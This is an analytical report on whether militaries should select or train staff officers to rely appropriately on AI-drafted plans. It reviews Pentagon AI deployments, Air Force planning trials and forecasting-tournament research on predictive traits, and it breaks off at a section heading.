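# Selecting or Training Military Staff for Calibrated Reliance on AI Advice

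## Calibrated reliance and the traits proposed as screens for it

A staff officer in a military headquarters prepares the plans and estimates that a commander uses to make decisions. In 2026, that work may begin with a course of action drafted by an AI system. A course of action is one complete way of carrying out a mission. The officer must accept, amend or reject the draft, sometimes within minutes. Such drafts are often right and sometimes wrong, so their value to a headquarters depends partly on how well its officers can tell the difference.

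Armed forces could improve that judgment by selecting officers whose traits help them weigh advice, or by training whoever holds the post. The traits psychologists have proposed include a habit of looking for evidence against one's own view, skill with probabilities, and general reasoning ability. A questionnaire or short test can measure each cheaply. But most of the research behind these measures was done on civilians, and much of it studied people forecasting events or solving problems without an adviser.

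### AI advice in headquarters in late 2026

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial chatbots, serves a workforce of more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It opened with Google's Gemini and added Grok and ChatGPT at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The portal handles sensitive but unclassified data, and officials intend the military version of ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. In 2025 a senior Pentagon official said that fewer than 50,000 of the department's people used any AI in their duties (The War Zone, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). By September 2026 the portal had drawn more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

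Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, is closer to operations. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes software agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department says the network does not select or strike targets on its own. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the agents will also recommend courses of action.

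Published figures on the quality of machine-drafted plans come mainly from US Air Force trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In DASH-2, held in summer 2025, crews matched weapons and aircraft to targets. The software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human crew took 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the software's plans would have worked. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave The War Zone the example of a plan that paired a target with an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud cover.

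DASH-3 followed that autumn with American, Canadian and British operators. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that AI tools generated plans in under a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met the same standard.

The comparison favoured the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the vendor of the 97 percent tool had normalized all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative documents beforehand. The organisers had also deliberately given the operators problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Ohlund judged none of the six companies' tools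 ready for operational use. Drafting courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online journal of military affairs, adds that the trial was a two-week sprint, not a deployment.

Later events have not yet filled the gap. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reported that in July 2026 analysts were still analyzing data from a larger follow-on held in May. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* covers a more recent two-week event and mentions workload data but no accuracy figures.

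### Reliance and its two errors

DASH-3 compared plans made by people with plans made by software. Henley does not report how well the operators sorted good machine plans from bad ones, only testimony that trust rose as the trial went on. One lieutenant, sceptical at first, came to see some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on.

Trust of that kind is an attitude, whereas reliance means acting on an AI system's advice, whatever one says about it. Calibrated reliance means following the advice when it is more likely to be right than one's own judgment, and not otherwise. People can rely on advice too much or too little, and these errors call for opposite remedies.

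| | Officer follows the advice | Officer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

An amended plan does not fit a scoring scheme that records advice only as accepted or rejected. An officer who keeps the proposed route but replaces the infrared-guided weapon has followed one part of the advice and rejected another, so a fair assessment would score the parts separately.

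The table sorts decisions by how they turned out, but calibrated reliance depends on what was likely at the time. If an officer follows a system that is right nine times in ten and it happens to be wrong, the table counts the decision as overreliance, even though the officer may not have judged badly. A single decision is therefore weak evidence about a person, and any assessment needs many of them.

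Under the definition, officers must also compare the system's accuracy with their own, so calibrated reliance depends on self-calibration, the match between how accurate people think they are and how accurate they actually are. That match is often poor. Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, asked 200 Americans to predict the winners of ten football games. On average they were 71 percent confident and 57 percent correct.

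The benefit of carefully sorting good advice from bad depends on how often the tool is right. Suppose a system is right in 97 cases out of 100. An officer who accepts everything makes three errors, while one who catches every bad plan but also rejects one good plan in 20 makes about five. If the system is right in only 70 cases, accepting everything produces 30 errors and the same careful checker makes three or four. The errors also differ in severity, because redoing a sound plan may take 19 minutes and executing an unsound one may get people killed. Still, a service that wants to know whether it needs unusually discerning officers has to know first how often its tools are wrong when given data as messy as a real headquarters would supply.

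### Five traits and their measures

Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) is the disposition to seek evidence against one's own views and to revise them. The psychologist Jonathan Baron developed the idea, and Haran and colleagues print a seven-item scale on which people rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. One item reads "People should take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs." Agreeing with others, such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", lowers the score. Researchers also use self-report to measure need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, with items such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems."

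The remaining measures have right answers. Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check and override an appealing wrong answer. The standard measure is the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Shane Frederick published in 2005. In its best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind first as the price of the ball, but the pair would then cost $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. Numeracy is skill with proportions, percentages and probabilities. A simple item is to calculate how many people in 1,000 will catch a disease if each has a 10 percent chance (100), and harder ones require combining several probabilities. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In Raven's matrices, a common test of it, the test-taker sees a grid of abstract figures with one missing and chooses the figure that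 completes the pattern from several options.

The difference between self-report and tests matters much more for selection than for research. Anyone who wants a post can see which answer to "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" will please the assessor, whereas volunteers in research studies had no such reason to shade their replies. Nobody can fake a correct solution to a matrix problem, but answers to puzzles leak, and a candidate who has seen the bat-and-ball problem before shows memory rather than reflection.

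The measures overlap less than their descriptions suggest. Among 183 online participants, Haran and colleagues found that actively open-minded thinking correlated at 0.36 with need for cognition, and that scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test correlated at 0.30 with each. A service that tested for one of these traits would mostly miss the others.

### Scoring forecasts and reading correlations

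Researchers usually validate these traits against forecasting accuracy, and the usual yardstick is the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 75 percent chance that a bridge will fall by Friday, and therefore 25 percent that it will stand. If it falls, the errors are 0.25 on each outcome, and the score is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. If it stands, the score is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125. Lower is better: zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.5. (Some researchers count only one of the two outcomes, which halves every figure.)

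The score rewards honest forecasts, and lower is better. If bridges of this kind fall three times in four, a forecaster who always says 75 percent will average 0.375, while one who always says 100 percent and one who always says 50 percent will both average 0.5.

A selection measure's validity is its correlation with the later performance it is meant to predict. A validity of 0 means the test is useless for that purpose, and 1 means it ranks people perfectly. Values in between are easy to misread, so the table shows what three of them mean for picking people, assuming that test scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

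| Validity | Chance that the higher scorer of two candidates is the better performer | Expected performance of those accepted, if a service takes the top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53 percent | 56th percentile |
| 0.3 | 60 percent | 66th percentile |
| 0.5 | 67 percent | 76th percentile |

At a correlation of 0.1, choosing between two officers by their test scores is barely better than tossing a coin. At 0.3, the test will often be wrong about an individual but still give a service a visible gain across hundreds of appointments. In the studies by Haran and colleagues, AOT's correlation with accuracy works out at roughly 0.2 to 0.3, and only on the tasks where it predicted accuracy at all.

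The last column also depends on the selection ratio, the share of candidates accepted. If a service must take 80 of every 100 candidates, a test with a validity of 0.3 raises expected performance only to about the 54th percentile.

### Selecting or training

Selection therefore needs a surplus of candidates. A portal with 2 million weekly users has no such surplus, so training and better tools are the only ways to improve how most of them rely on AI. Selection could matter for a smaller set of posts, such as those of the planners who will vet options from Agent Network. Those posts may become more consequential if headquarters shrink as the War on the Rocks essay proposes, cutting the people who produce information and keeping the experienced people who can challenge it.

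Training reaches everyone in post, but it must be repeated for new arrivals, and its effects may fade. It may also improve strong and weak officers equally, which would leave the gap between them that selection exploits. Selection and training can overlap, since a trait used as a screen may be teachable. Haran and colleagues point to two courses from the 1980s, one eight months long, that improved students' thinking, and suggest using such courses for forecasters if they turn out to improve forecasting too.

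### Three inferences behind trait screening

A service that screened staff officers for AOT or numeracy based on existing research would be making three inferences, any of which could be wrong even if the other two were right. The first is that traits associated with accurate forecasting are also associated with good use of advice. The second is that findings about advice in general apply to advice from AI, and the third is that findings about civilians apply to military staff.

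**From forecasting accuracy to use of advice.** A forecaster produces an answer, while an officer with a machine-drafted plan has to judge one. War on the Rocks likewise argues that, in staff work, reviewing a polished recommendation at machine speed is a different mental task from building it. A trait that predicts forecasting skill may therefore predict good use of advice only weakly, even if the two skills are related. If the trait affects use of advice only through forecasting skill, and forecasting skill correlates 0.3 with both the trait and good use of advice, then the trait correlates only 0.09 with good use of advice.

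The experiments by Haran and colleagues suggest when the inference might hold. In one, participants could view a scatter of shapes for four seconds at a time, as often as they liked, before judging which shape was most common. People high in AOT were more accurate, largely because they chose to look more often. When the researchers fixed the number of looks for another 220 people, AOT no longer predicted accuracy. In the football study, participants could look up facts about the teams. People higher in AOT again tended to search more, and they tended to make better predictions for games the stronger team won. In the four games out of ten that were upsets, people who gathered more facts did worse (a correlation of −0.50). AOT gave no advantage in those games and may have made predictions slightly worse.

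AOT may therefore help a staff officer most when there is time to query the data behind a plan, and little when the plan arrives finished and the commander wants an answer in a minute. If an adversary has fed decoys into the sensors, an officer who checks the plan against the same sensors could become more confident in a bad plan. Haran and colleagues acknowledge that participants in the shape-counting task had no prior opinion to give up. Open-mindedness might matter more for an officer who has already sketched a plan and so has one.

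AI drafts give fewer cues about their reliability than human advisers do. An adviser who has forgotten the weather will often hesitate when asked about it, and colleagues learn over months whose estimates to check. The plan with the infrared weapon presumably looked as finished as the sound plans beside it, and there were ten plans to read instead of three. What an officer learns about one system's mistakes may also go out of date quickly, since GenAI.mil went from one family of models to three in under a year. War on the Rocks cites work by Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, on how little a "human in the loop" protects when the interface nudges users to defer. If interface design accounts for most of the variation in reliance, traits can explain less of it.

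**From civilians to military staff.** The participants in these three experiments were American adults who earned 50 cents for an online survey, plus a chance of a small prize in the football study. Officers work under time pressure and within a chain of command, and they know their subject. Knowledge may matter more than disposition, since self-rated expertise predicted who got the result right in the football upsets and AOT did not. Officers have also already passed academic and aptitude selection, which causes range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when everyone in the sample scores high. A numeracy test that works on the general public may therefore barely distinguish one major from another. The test would also need incremental validity, meaning that it improves prediction beyond the entrance tests the services already use.

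## Traits and accuracy in forecasting tournaments

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research branch of the US intelligence community, started a contest to forecast world events. A National Academy of Sciences report had called for systematic tracking of the accuracy of intelligence analysts' forecasts. Five university research groups competed, and forecasting in a successor contest began in 2018. In both contests, participants took psychological tests before making any forecasts, and their forecasts could later be checked against what happened. The contests are therefore a large civilian trial of whether actively open-minded thinking (AOT), cognitive reflection and numeracy are associated with good judgement on the kind of question an intelligence staff has to answer.

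### The first tournament

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied forecasters from the group that beat its four competitors two years in a row. They included only the 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. Together, these people made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions.

IARPA chose the questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012 and whether Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt between 3 October and 30 November 2011. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and forecasters could revise their probabilities as often as they liked until a question closed. Forecasters also chose which questions to answer and attempted 121 on average.

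Every participant had at least a bachelor's degree, and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training. The average age was 36, and 83 percent were men. In age and schooling, the participants were probably closer to a staff college class than the online survey-takers in Haran's experiments were. However, they had volunteered out of interest in world affairs, and their pay did not depend on accuracy.

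The forecasters' average Brier score was 0.30, much better than the 0.53 they would have scored by giving every outcome the same probability. Mellers and colleagues compared each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question and then averaged the results, so that people could not look skilled by choosing easy questions. These relative scores had a reliability of 0.88, meaning that 88% of the differences in scores reflected something stable about people and not chance. Luck therefore played a small part once a person had answered many questions, and there was a stable skill for the tests to predict.

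### Correlations with accuracy

The table gives each measure's correlation with accuracy, with the signs reversed where necessary so that a higher number means better forecasting.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raven's matrices (fluid intelligence) | 0.23 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.15 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Numeracy | 0.09 |
| Political knowledge, first and second quiz | 0.18 and 0.20 |
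| Training in probabilistic reasoning | 0.17 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Belief updating (forecasts made per question) | 0.49 |

Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) and numeracy are the weakest predictors of accuracy among these traits. If two forecasters differ in AOT, the one with the higher score is more accurate about 53 percent of the time. For Raven's matrices the figure is 57 percent, which is still modest.

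AOT was also the best predictor of accuracy among three measures of open-mindedness. Mellers and colleagues tried a scale of need for closure, the wish to reach a conclusion quickly, and asked people whether they thought more like a fox, who knows many small things, or a hedgehog, who knows one big thing. Neither measure had a statistically significant relationship with accuracy. When researchers try several measures and one works, its correlation is likely to be slightly inflated.

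Belief updating has by far the largest correlation, and *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a later review, also lists frequent small updates among the best predictors of forecasting skill. Part of this advantage comes from timing. A forecaster who updates in a question's last week has information that nobody had when it opened, and the score averages accuracy over all the days of the forecast. When Mellers and colleagues counted only each person's first forecast, the effect of updating disappeared, but the associations with the other variables in their model, including ability, knowledge and AOT, remained strong.

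An officer who must accept or reject a machine-drafted plan within minutes is like someone making a first forecast, with little chance to update. Whatever the traits contribute to accuracy in a tournament is present from the first forecast, so a short deadline does not by itself rule out using them to screen officers.

### Combining the predictors

Several weak predictors can predict accuracy better when combined. The multiple correlation is the correlation between accuracy and the best weighted combination of a set of measures. Mellers and colleagues reported multiple correlations of 0.31 for dispositions (what people brought with them), 0.34 for the situation (training and teamwork) and 0.54 for behaviour (updating and time spent). The multiple correlation was 0.64 for all three sets together and 0.58 for situation and behaviour without dispositions.

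The figure of 0.31 is for a general ability score that combines the reasoning tests, AOT, and political knowledge, so it does not measure the value of thinking traits alone. The knowledge quizzes asked people to judge statements such as "Azerbaijan and Armenia have formally settled their border dispute." Knowing such facts is useful, but an armed force can teach them. A rough estimate from the correlations that Mellers and colleagues publish is that, without the knowledge quizzes, Raven's, the CRT, numeracy, and AOT together correlate at about 0.25 with accuracy.

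Mellers and colleagues also calculated the multiple correlations on the same people they used to fit the weights, rather than cross-validating the weights on a separate group. Weights fitted to one sample partly reflect chance patterns in it, so they predict less well in the next. With three predictors and about 600 people, the loss should be small, and a standard adjustment lowers the correlation from 0.31 to about 0.30. But the adjustment only covers new samples of similar people, and nobody knows whether the best weights for volunteers interested in geopolitics would also be the best for logistics officers.

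The comparison between dispositions and situation favours training more than the similar correlations imply. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned people to training and teams, so the correlations for those conditions reflect the effects of training and teamwork. They could not assign Raven's scores, and people who do well on such tests may differ in other ways that help them forecast.

### Correcting for unreliable tests

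The trait correlations may be too low because the tests were short and some were poor. A person can misread a puzzle or guess the right answer, and errors like these add differences between scores that have nothing to do with the trait. They pull the observed correlation towards zero. Statisticians estimate the correlation that error-free measures would give by dividing:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the test × reliability of the accuracy score)

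The AOT scale had a reliability of 0.65, and the accuracy score had a reliability of 0.88. Dividing their observed correlation of 0.10 by the square root of the product of these reliabilities, 0.756, gives a corrected correlation of 0.13. For the CRT, which had a reliability of 0.55, the same correction changes the correlation from 0.15 to 0.22 (0.15 ÷ 0.696).

| Measure | Observed correlation | Reliability of the test | Corrected correlation |
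|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Numeracy | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.29 (not credible) |

The correction makes numeracy appear as good a predictor as Raven's matrices, but the corrected figure is too uncertain to trust. Between 86 and 93 percent of the forecasters solved each of the scale's three problems, so most people got full marks and the test barely separated them. When reliability is that close to zero, small differences in it change the corrected correlation greatly. The correlation would be 0.43 with a reliability of 0.05, but 0.18 with a reliability of 0.30. The correction also magnifies the margin of error on the observed correlation of 0.09, so the corrected figure could lie anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.52. This tournament is best treated as not having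 tested numeracy, and the evidence on it has to come from elsewhere.

Even the sound corrections need care in selection decisions, because they describe the trait itself, while a service has to select on test scores that contain measurement error. A longer questionnaire would recover only a little of the lost correlation. Doubling the AOT scale to 14 items of the same quality would raise its correlation with accuracy from 0.10 to about 0.11.

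### Correcting for a select sample

The forecasters were also an unusually able group, so range restriction may have weakened the trait correlations. They averaged 2.10 out of 3 on the CRT, close to the 2.18 average for students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On the short form of Raven's, they averaged 8.56 out of 12, compared with 7.07 for a sample of first-year students at the University of Toronto.

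How much the correlations suffered depends on how much wider the spread of scores is in the population of interest. Writing *r* for the observed correlation and *u* for the wider spread divided by the sample's spread (both as standard deviations), the usual correction is:

corrected correlation = *r* × *u* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

If scores in the wider population were one and a half times as spread out as among the forecasters, the correlation for Raven's would rise from 0.23 to 0.33 and for AOT from 0.10 to 0.15. These figures are illustrative. Mellers and colleagues report the comparison groups' averages but not their spreads, so the true value of *u* can't be calculated from their figures.

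CRT scores varied considerably despite their high average. Their standard deviation was 0.97, compared with 1.12 if people were spread evenly over the four possible scores. Correcting to that even spread raises the CRT's correlation only from 0.15 to 0.17. The range of AOT scores looks more restricted. Forecasters averaged 5.91 on a scale from 1 to 7, and none scored below the midpoint of 4. People who openly dislike changing their minds were missing from the sample, either because they do not volunteer for forecasting tournaments or because those who do volunteer avoid admitting it.

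For an armed force, the right comparison group is the candidates for a post, not the public. If those candidates are all experienced officers, their scores may vary as little as the forecasters' did. The uncorrected correlations would then be the better guide to what a test would achieve, and correcting them to the general population would overstate the gain.

### AOT and the search for information

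The most encouraging results for AOT come from experiments by Haran and colleagues, in which people high in AOT were more accurate because they gathered more information before answering. The same participants completed measures of need for cognition, grit (perseverance towards long-term goals) and the tendency to hold out for the best option, but none of these predicted accuracy as AOT did. In the shape-counting task, CRT scores did not predict accuracy either, and AOT was still linked to accuracy through information gathering after Haran and colleagues controlled for CRT scores and age.

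The experiments did not measure general intelligence except through the CRT, a three-item stand-in, so the result could reflect brighter people both scoring higher on AOT and searching more. The tournament data suggest this is not the main explanation, since AOT correlated at only 0.10 with Raven's scores.

The tournament data give little support to the idea that actively open-minded thinking (AOT) works through effort. Among the 743 forecasters, AOT correlated at 0.05 with how often people updated and at 0.05 with how long they spent before forecasting, while Raven's scores correlated at 0.17 with updating. When Mellers and colleagues modeled all the variables together, ability and knowledge improved accuracy partly through more frequent updating, but AOT had no such path.

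This does not refute the experiments, because neither measure captures how much a forecaster read, and forecasters in teams shared news articles, which would shrink the advantage of searching on one's own. But the mechanism that makes AOT attractive for staff posts, a habit of looking further before deciding, has support from small online tasks and little from the largest test on real events.

### The second tournament

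Participants in IARPA's successor contest made their forecasts in 2018 and 2019. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) reports on one research group's two seasons. The first analysis covers 326 unpaid volunteers, who each forecast about 14 of 188 questions. For the second season, the organisers hired 547 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and each forecast about 55 of 398 questions.

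Himmelstein and colleagues used better tests of ability than the three easy numeracy problems. The Berlin Numeracy Scale has four questions on statistics and probability, and its reliability was 0.70 in the first season and 0.66 in the second. In the Number Series test, people work out the rule behind a sequence of numbers and continue it. The ranges in the table reflect three ways of scoring a forecaster's accuracy.

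| Test | 326 volunteers, 2018 | 547 paid workers, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Number Series | 0.15 to 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Berlin Numeracy | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.23 to 0.28 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.20 to 0.22 | not used |
| Matrix reasoning | 0.10 to 0.15 | not used |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.00 to 0.04 |

Numeracy does predict forecasting accuracy when measured with a proper test, and the 0.09 from the first tournament was too low. Both ability tests used in 2019 predicted accuracy better than they had in 2018. One likely reason is that each person answered more questions, which made the accuracy scores less noisy. Another may be range restriction, since people who volunteer for a forecasting contest may vary less in ability than paid workers.

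AOT showed the opposite pattern. It was one of the better predictors among the volunteers but predicted almost nothing among the paid workers. Himmelstein and colleagues suggest that this may be because the scale's reliability fell from 0.64 to 0.24. That can only be part of the explanation, because even a scale that unreliable should have shown a correlation of about 0.1 if the trait had mattered as much in 2019 as in 2018. They also attribute 27 percent of the variation that their 2019 model explained to AOT, which is hard to reconcile with correlations of zero to 0.04. Both results are weakly supported because the 2019 scale was so unreliable.

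For a personnel department, the collapse in reliability may be the more useful finding. The questionnaire's internal consistency was acceptable when enthusiasts filled it in but collapsed when people answered it as one more task in a paid job. Officers completing a form for a posting board are not exactly like either group, but they are not taking part for fun, and they have reasons to shade their answers that the paid workers lacked.

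How well education predicts accuracy depends on the sample. In 2018, education accounted for 44 percent of the variation that individual differences explained, more than intelligence did. In 2019 it accounted for less than 1 percent, probably because only 11 percent of the paid workers had a bachelor's degree, so education varied little. It would also predict little in a headquarters where nearly every officer has a bachelor's degree.

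### Personality scales against SAT scores

Researchers at Draper Laboratory in Massachusetts studied selection more directly. In *Personality, Cognitive Style, Motivation, and Aptitude Predict Systematic Trends in Analytic Forecasting*, Poore, Forlines and colleagues (2014) tested whether scales of personality, thinking style and motivation could compete with aptitude measures, such as scores on the SAT college entrance exam, as a way of choosing analysts. They gave 927 people from across the United States a long battery of tests and 129 geopolitical questions over a year.

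The scales reduced to four broad dimensions, which predicted accuracy no better than the aptitude tests did. They affected accuracy mainly through confidence, because people with different styles misjudged how sure to be in different ways. When Poore and colleagues looked for criteria that would select accurate people while limiting bias in their confidence, the scales were competitive with the aptitude tests.

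This is a better argument for measuring thinking style than the raw accuracy figures. An officer who is too sure of their own judgement will reject good advice, however clever they are. But the study measured people's confidence in forecasts they made alone, and did not test whether they would take a recommendation.

### Tournament forecasting and staff work

Tournaments reward accuracy more directly than headquarters do. The forecasters gave numerical probabilities and saw their scores each time a question closed. Mellers and colleagues point out that intelligence analysts often make forecasts too vague to score, and so may never find out that they were wrong. The Brier score penalises errors in both directions equally, whereas analysts are pressed to avoid whichever mistake last caused a scandal. They tend to report more threats after a missed attack and fewer after a false alarm. An officer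 who has recently approved a bad machine-drafted plan may reject the next few good ones for the same reason, and these studies do not indicate whether AOT or numeracy protects against that.

Professional experience does not guarantee good judgment. Mellers and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Reyna and colleagues, in which the framing of a risky choice swayed intelligence analysts more than it swayed college students. If years on the job can create habits that puzzles and questionnaires do not detect, correlations found among volunteers will overstate how well such tests rank professionals.

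*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* suggests that, as algorithms spread, organisations might start to look for people who can ask diagnostic questions or find new sets of past cases to compare with the present one. Either skill could help an officer examine a plan drafted by software, but the tests in these tournaments were not designed to measure either skill.

### What each trait adds to general ability

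Armed forces already test general ability in some form, so a new screen has to improve on that. The correlations from the first tournament make it possible to estimate how each trait relates to accuracy among people with the same Raven's score. The CRT correlates at 0.15 with accuracy and at 0.38 with Raven's, which itself correlates at 0.23 with accuracy. Holding Raven's constant gives:

(0.15 − 0.23 × 0.38) ÷ √((1 − 0.23²) × (1 − 0.38²)) = 0.07

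The Cognitive Reflection Test loses more than half its predictive value. The same calculation lowers the estimate for numeracy from 0.09 to 0.06 and the estimate for actively open-minded thinking (AOT) from 0.10 to 0.08. Each of these estimates has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way, so their order means little, and only the one for AOT is clearly above zero.

Measuring the CRT more reliably would not make it more useful alongside the other measures. Correcting for unreliability raises its correlation with accuracy to 0.22, but also raises its correlation with Raven's from 0.38 to about 0.61. With all the measures corrected, the CRT adds even less than before (about 0.05). Much of what it measures appears to be general reasoning ability, which a longer reasoning test measures more reliably.

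Numeracy is harder to judge because the first tournament measured it badly. In the second, it predicted accuracy about as well as Number Series did, so a good numeracy test is a reasonable choice for a service that has no ability test. It is unclear whether adding one would help a service that already has an ability test, because Himmelstein and colleagues treated numeracy as one part of intelligence and did not test whether it predicts accuracy independently of the other parts.

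Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) is the trait most likely to capture something that ability tests miss, and Haran's experiments suggest why it might matter. But its effect is very small. When Mellers and colleagues entered AOT alongside ability, political knowledge, training and teamwork, it was no longer statistically significant. In their fullest model, its weight was 0.07 (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13), compared with 0.24 for intelligence. In the paid workers' 2019 forecasts, even the simple correlation between AOT and accuracy did not replicate.

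The CRT, numeracy and AOT therefore add little to a test of general ability. In the first tournament's data, adding all three to Raven's matrices raises the correlation with accuracy from 0.23 to about 0.25. For a service that takes the top fifth of its candidates, that would raise the expected forecasting performance of those selected from about the 63rd percentile to the 64th.

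## Short skill tests and track records as predictors of forecasting accuracy

The traits measured in the forecasting tournaments predicted accuracy only weakly, with most correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. Testing people on a sample of the work, or checking how accurate they have been before, predicts forecasting accuracy considerably better than questionnaires do.

### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

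In November 2024, a team led by the psychologist Mark Himmelstein posted *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, which describes a one-hour test meant to find good forecasters without a months-long tournament. The paper still appears to be a preprint, since *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) cites it without a journal.

In one part of the test, people forecast real quantities. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, gives the example of the 12-month change in US food prices in May 2024. People give five numbers in rising order, called quantile forecasts. The lowest, middle and highest might be the numbers that they think the outcome has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. Someone who is unsure should spread the five numbers widely.

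The scoring rule penalises each number by its distance from the outcome, with a heavier penalty for a miss on the side the forecaster called unlikely. For a forecast *q* at probability level *p* and an outcome *y*, the standard form is:

penalty = *p* × (*y* − *q*) if the outcome is above the forecast

penalty = (1 − *p*) × (*q* − *y*) if the outcome is below it

Suppose a forecaster puts the 95th percentile for food inflation at 4 percent. The penalty is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 if inflation turns out to be 2 percent, and 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 if it turns out to be 6 percent. People do best under this rule by reporting what they believe. To compare errors in dollars with errors in percentages, the researchers divide each error by the standard deviation of that quantity's past values. The forecasts take minutes to make, but nobody can score them until the real figures come out, usually a month or more later.

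The other part consists of reasoning problems, which testers can score immediately. Some require Bayesian reasoning, revising a probability by the right amount when new evidence arrives. Others test sensitivity to base rates, or how common something is in the first place. Suppose a warning system detects 90 percent of real raids and gives a false alarm on 10 percent of quiet days, and raids come on one day in 100. Only about 8 percent of alarms (0.009 ÷ 0.108) then occur on days with a raid, because quiet days are much more common. A related task measures denominator neglect, the tendency to prefer 9 chances in 100 to 1 chance in 10 because nine is larger than one.

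According to the preprint's abstract, base-rate sensitivity and Bayesian reasoning predict accuracy even after controlling for traditional intelligence measures. If so, they have the incremental validity that numeracy and the CRT mostly lacked in the first tournament. The abstract does not give the size of this improvement, and the measures overlap considerably with ordinary reasoning tests. In pilot data from the same project, denominator neglect scores correlated at 0.58 with Raven's matrices.

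The team also tested superforecasters, people who had finished in the top 2 percent of their group in a season of the first tournament. The top fifth of ordinary test-takers forecast about as accurately as the superforecasters. Two-thirds of the superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile on the test, so a service that accepted only the top quarter would have turned away a third of these proven forecasters.

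### Shorter and adaptive versions

Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, examined which of the reasoning tasks are worth the time they take. They borrowed a method from university entrance exams, in which a computer picks each question according to how the candidate has done so far. Here the computer picks whole tests. The underlying model gives a person's expected score on a test, as a share of the range between the worst and best scores:

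expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*b* + *aθ*))

In this formula *θ* is the person's proficiency, *b* is how easy the test is, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with proficiency. If *b* is 0 and *a* is 1, the expected score is 50 percent for an average person and 73 percent for someone one standard deviation above average. If *a* is 2, the second score rises to 88 percent, so the test separates the two people more clearly. After each test the computer re-estimates *θ* and chooses the remaining test that should most reduce the uncertainty in that estimate, either in total or per minute of testing.

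In a pilot, 170 people recruited through Facebook took the full set of tests and forecast 15 quantities. The model's estimates of their proficiency correlated at 0.71 with their forecasting accuracy. A plain average of their test scores correlated at 0.70, so the model is mainly useful for showing which tests a service could drop.

| Tests taken in the pilot | Time | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
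| All 20 scores | 103 minutes | 0.70 |
| Quick tests plus Raven's and a second abstract reasoning test | 38 minutes | 0.67 |
| Quick tests only (including CRT, denominator neglect and numeracy) | 17 minutes | 0.61 |

About eight months later, 1,194 new people took the same tests and forecast 36 quantities, many of them the same as in the pilot but for different dates. The correlation was 0.67. Merkle and colleagues got almost the same results when they scored these people with the pilot's settings as when they ran a fresh analysis. The model estimates proficiency from test scores alone, so it could not fit chance patterns in forecasting accuracy. That makes this a better check than the first tournament's multiple correlations were.

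The evidence for adapting the tests to each person is weaker. Merkle and colleagues tested the procedure only by replaying it on stored answers from 146 pilot participants. The procedure put the tests in much the same order for nearly everyone, starting with denominator neglect, so a fixed sequence might work just as well. The last 30 minutes of testing added little.

Most of the tests gave more information about weak forecasters than about strong ones, so they are better suited to screening out people who struggle with probabilities than to ranking a shortlist of able officers.

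### The claim to explain 75 percent of the variance

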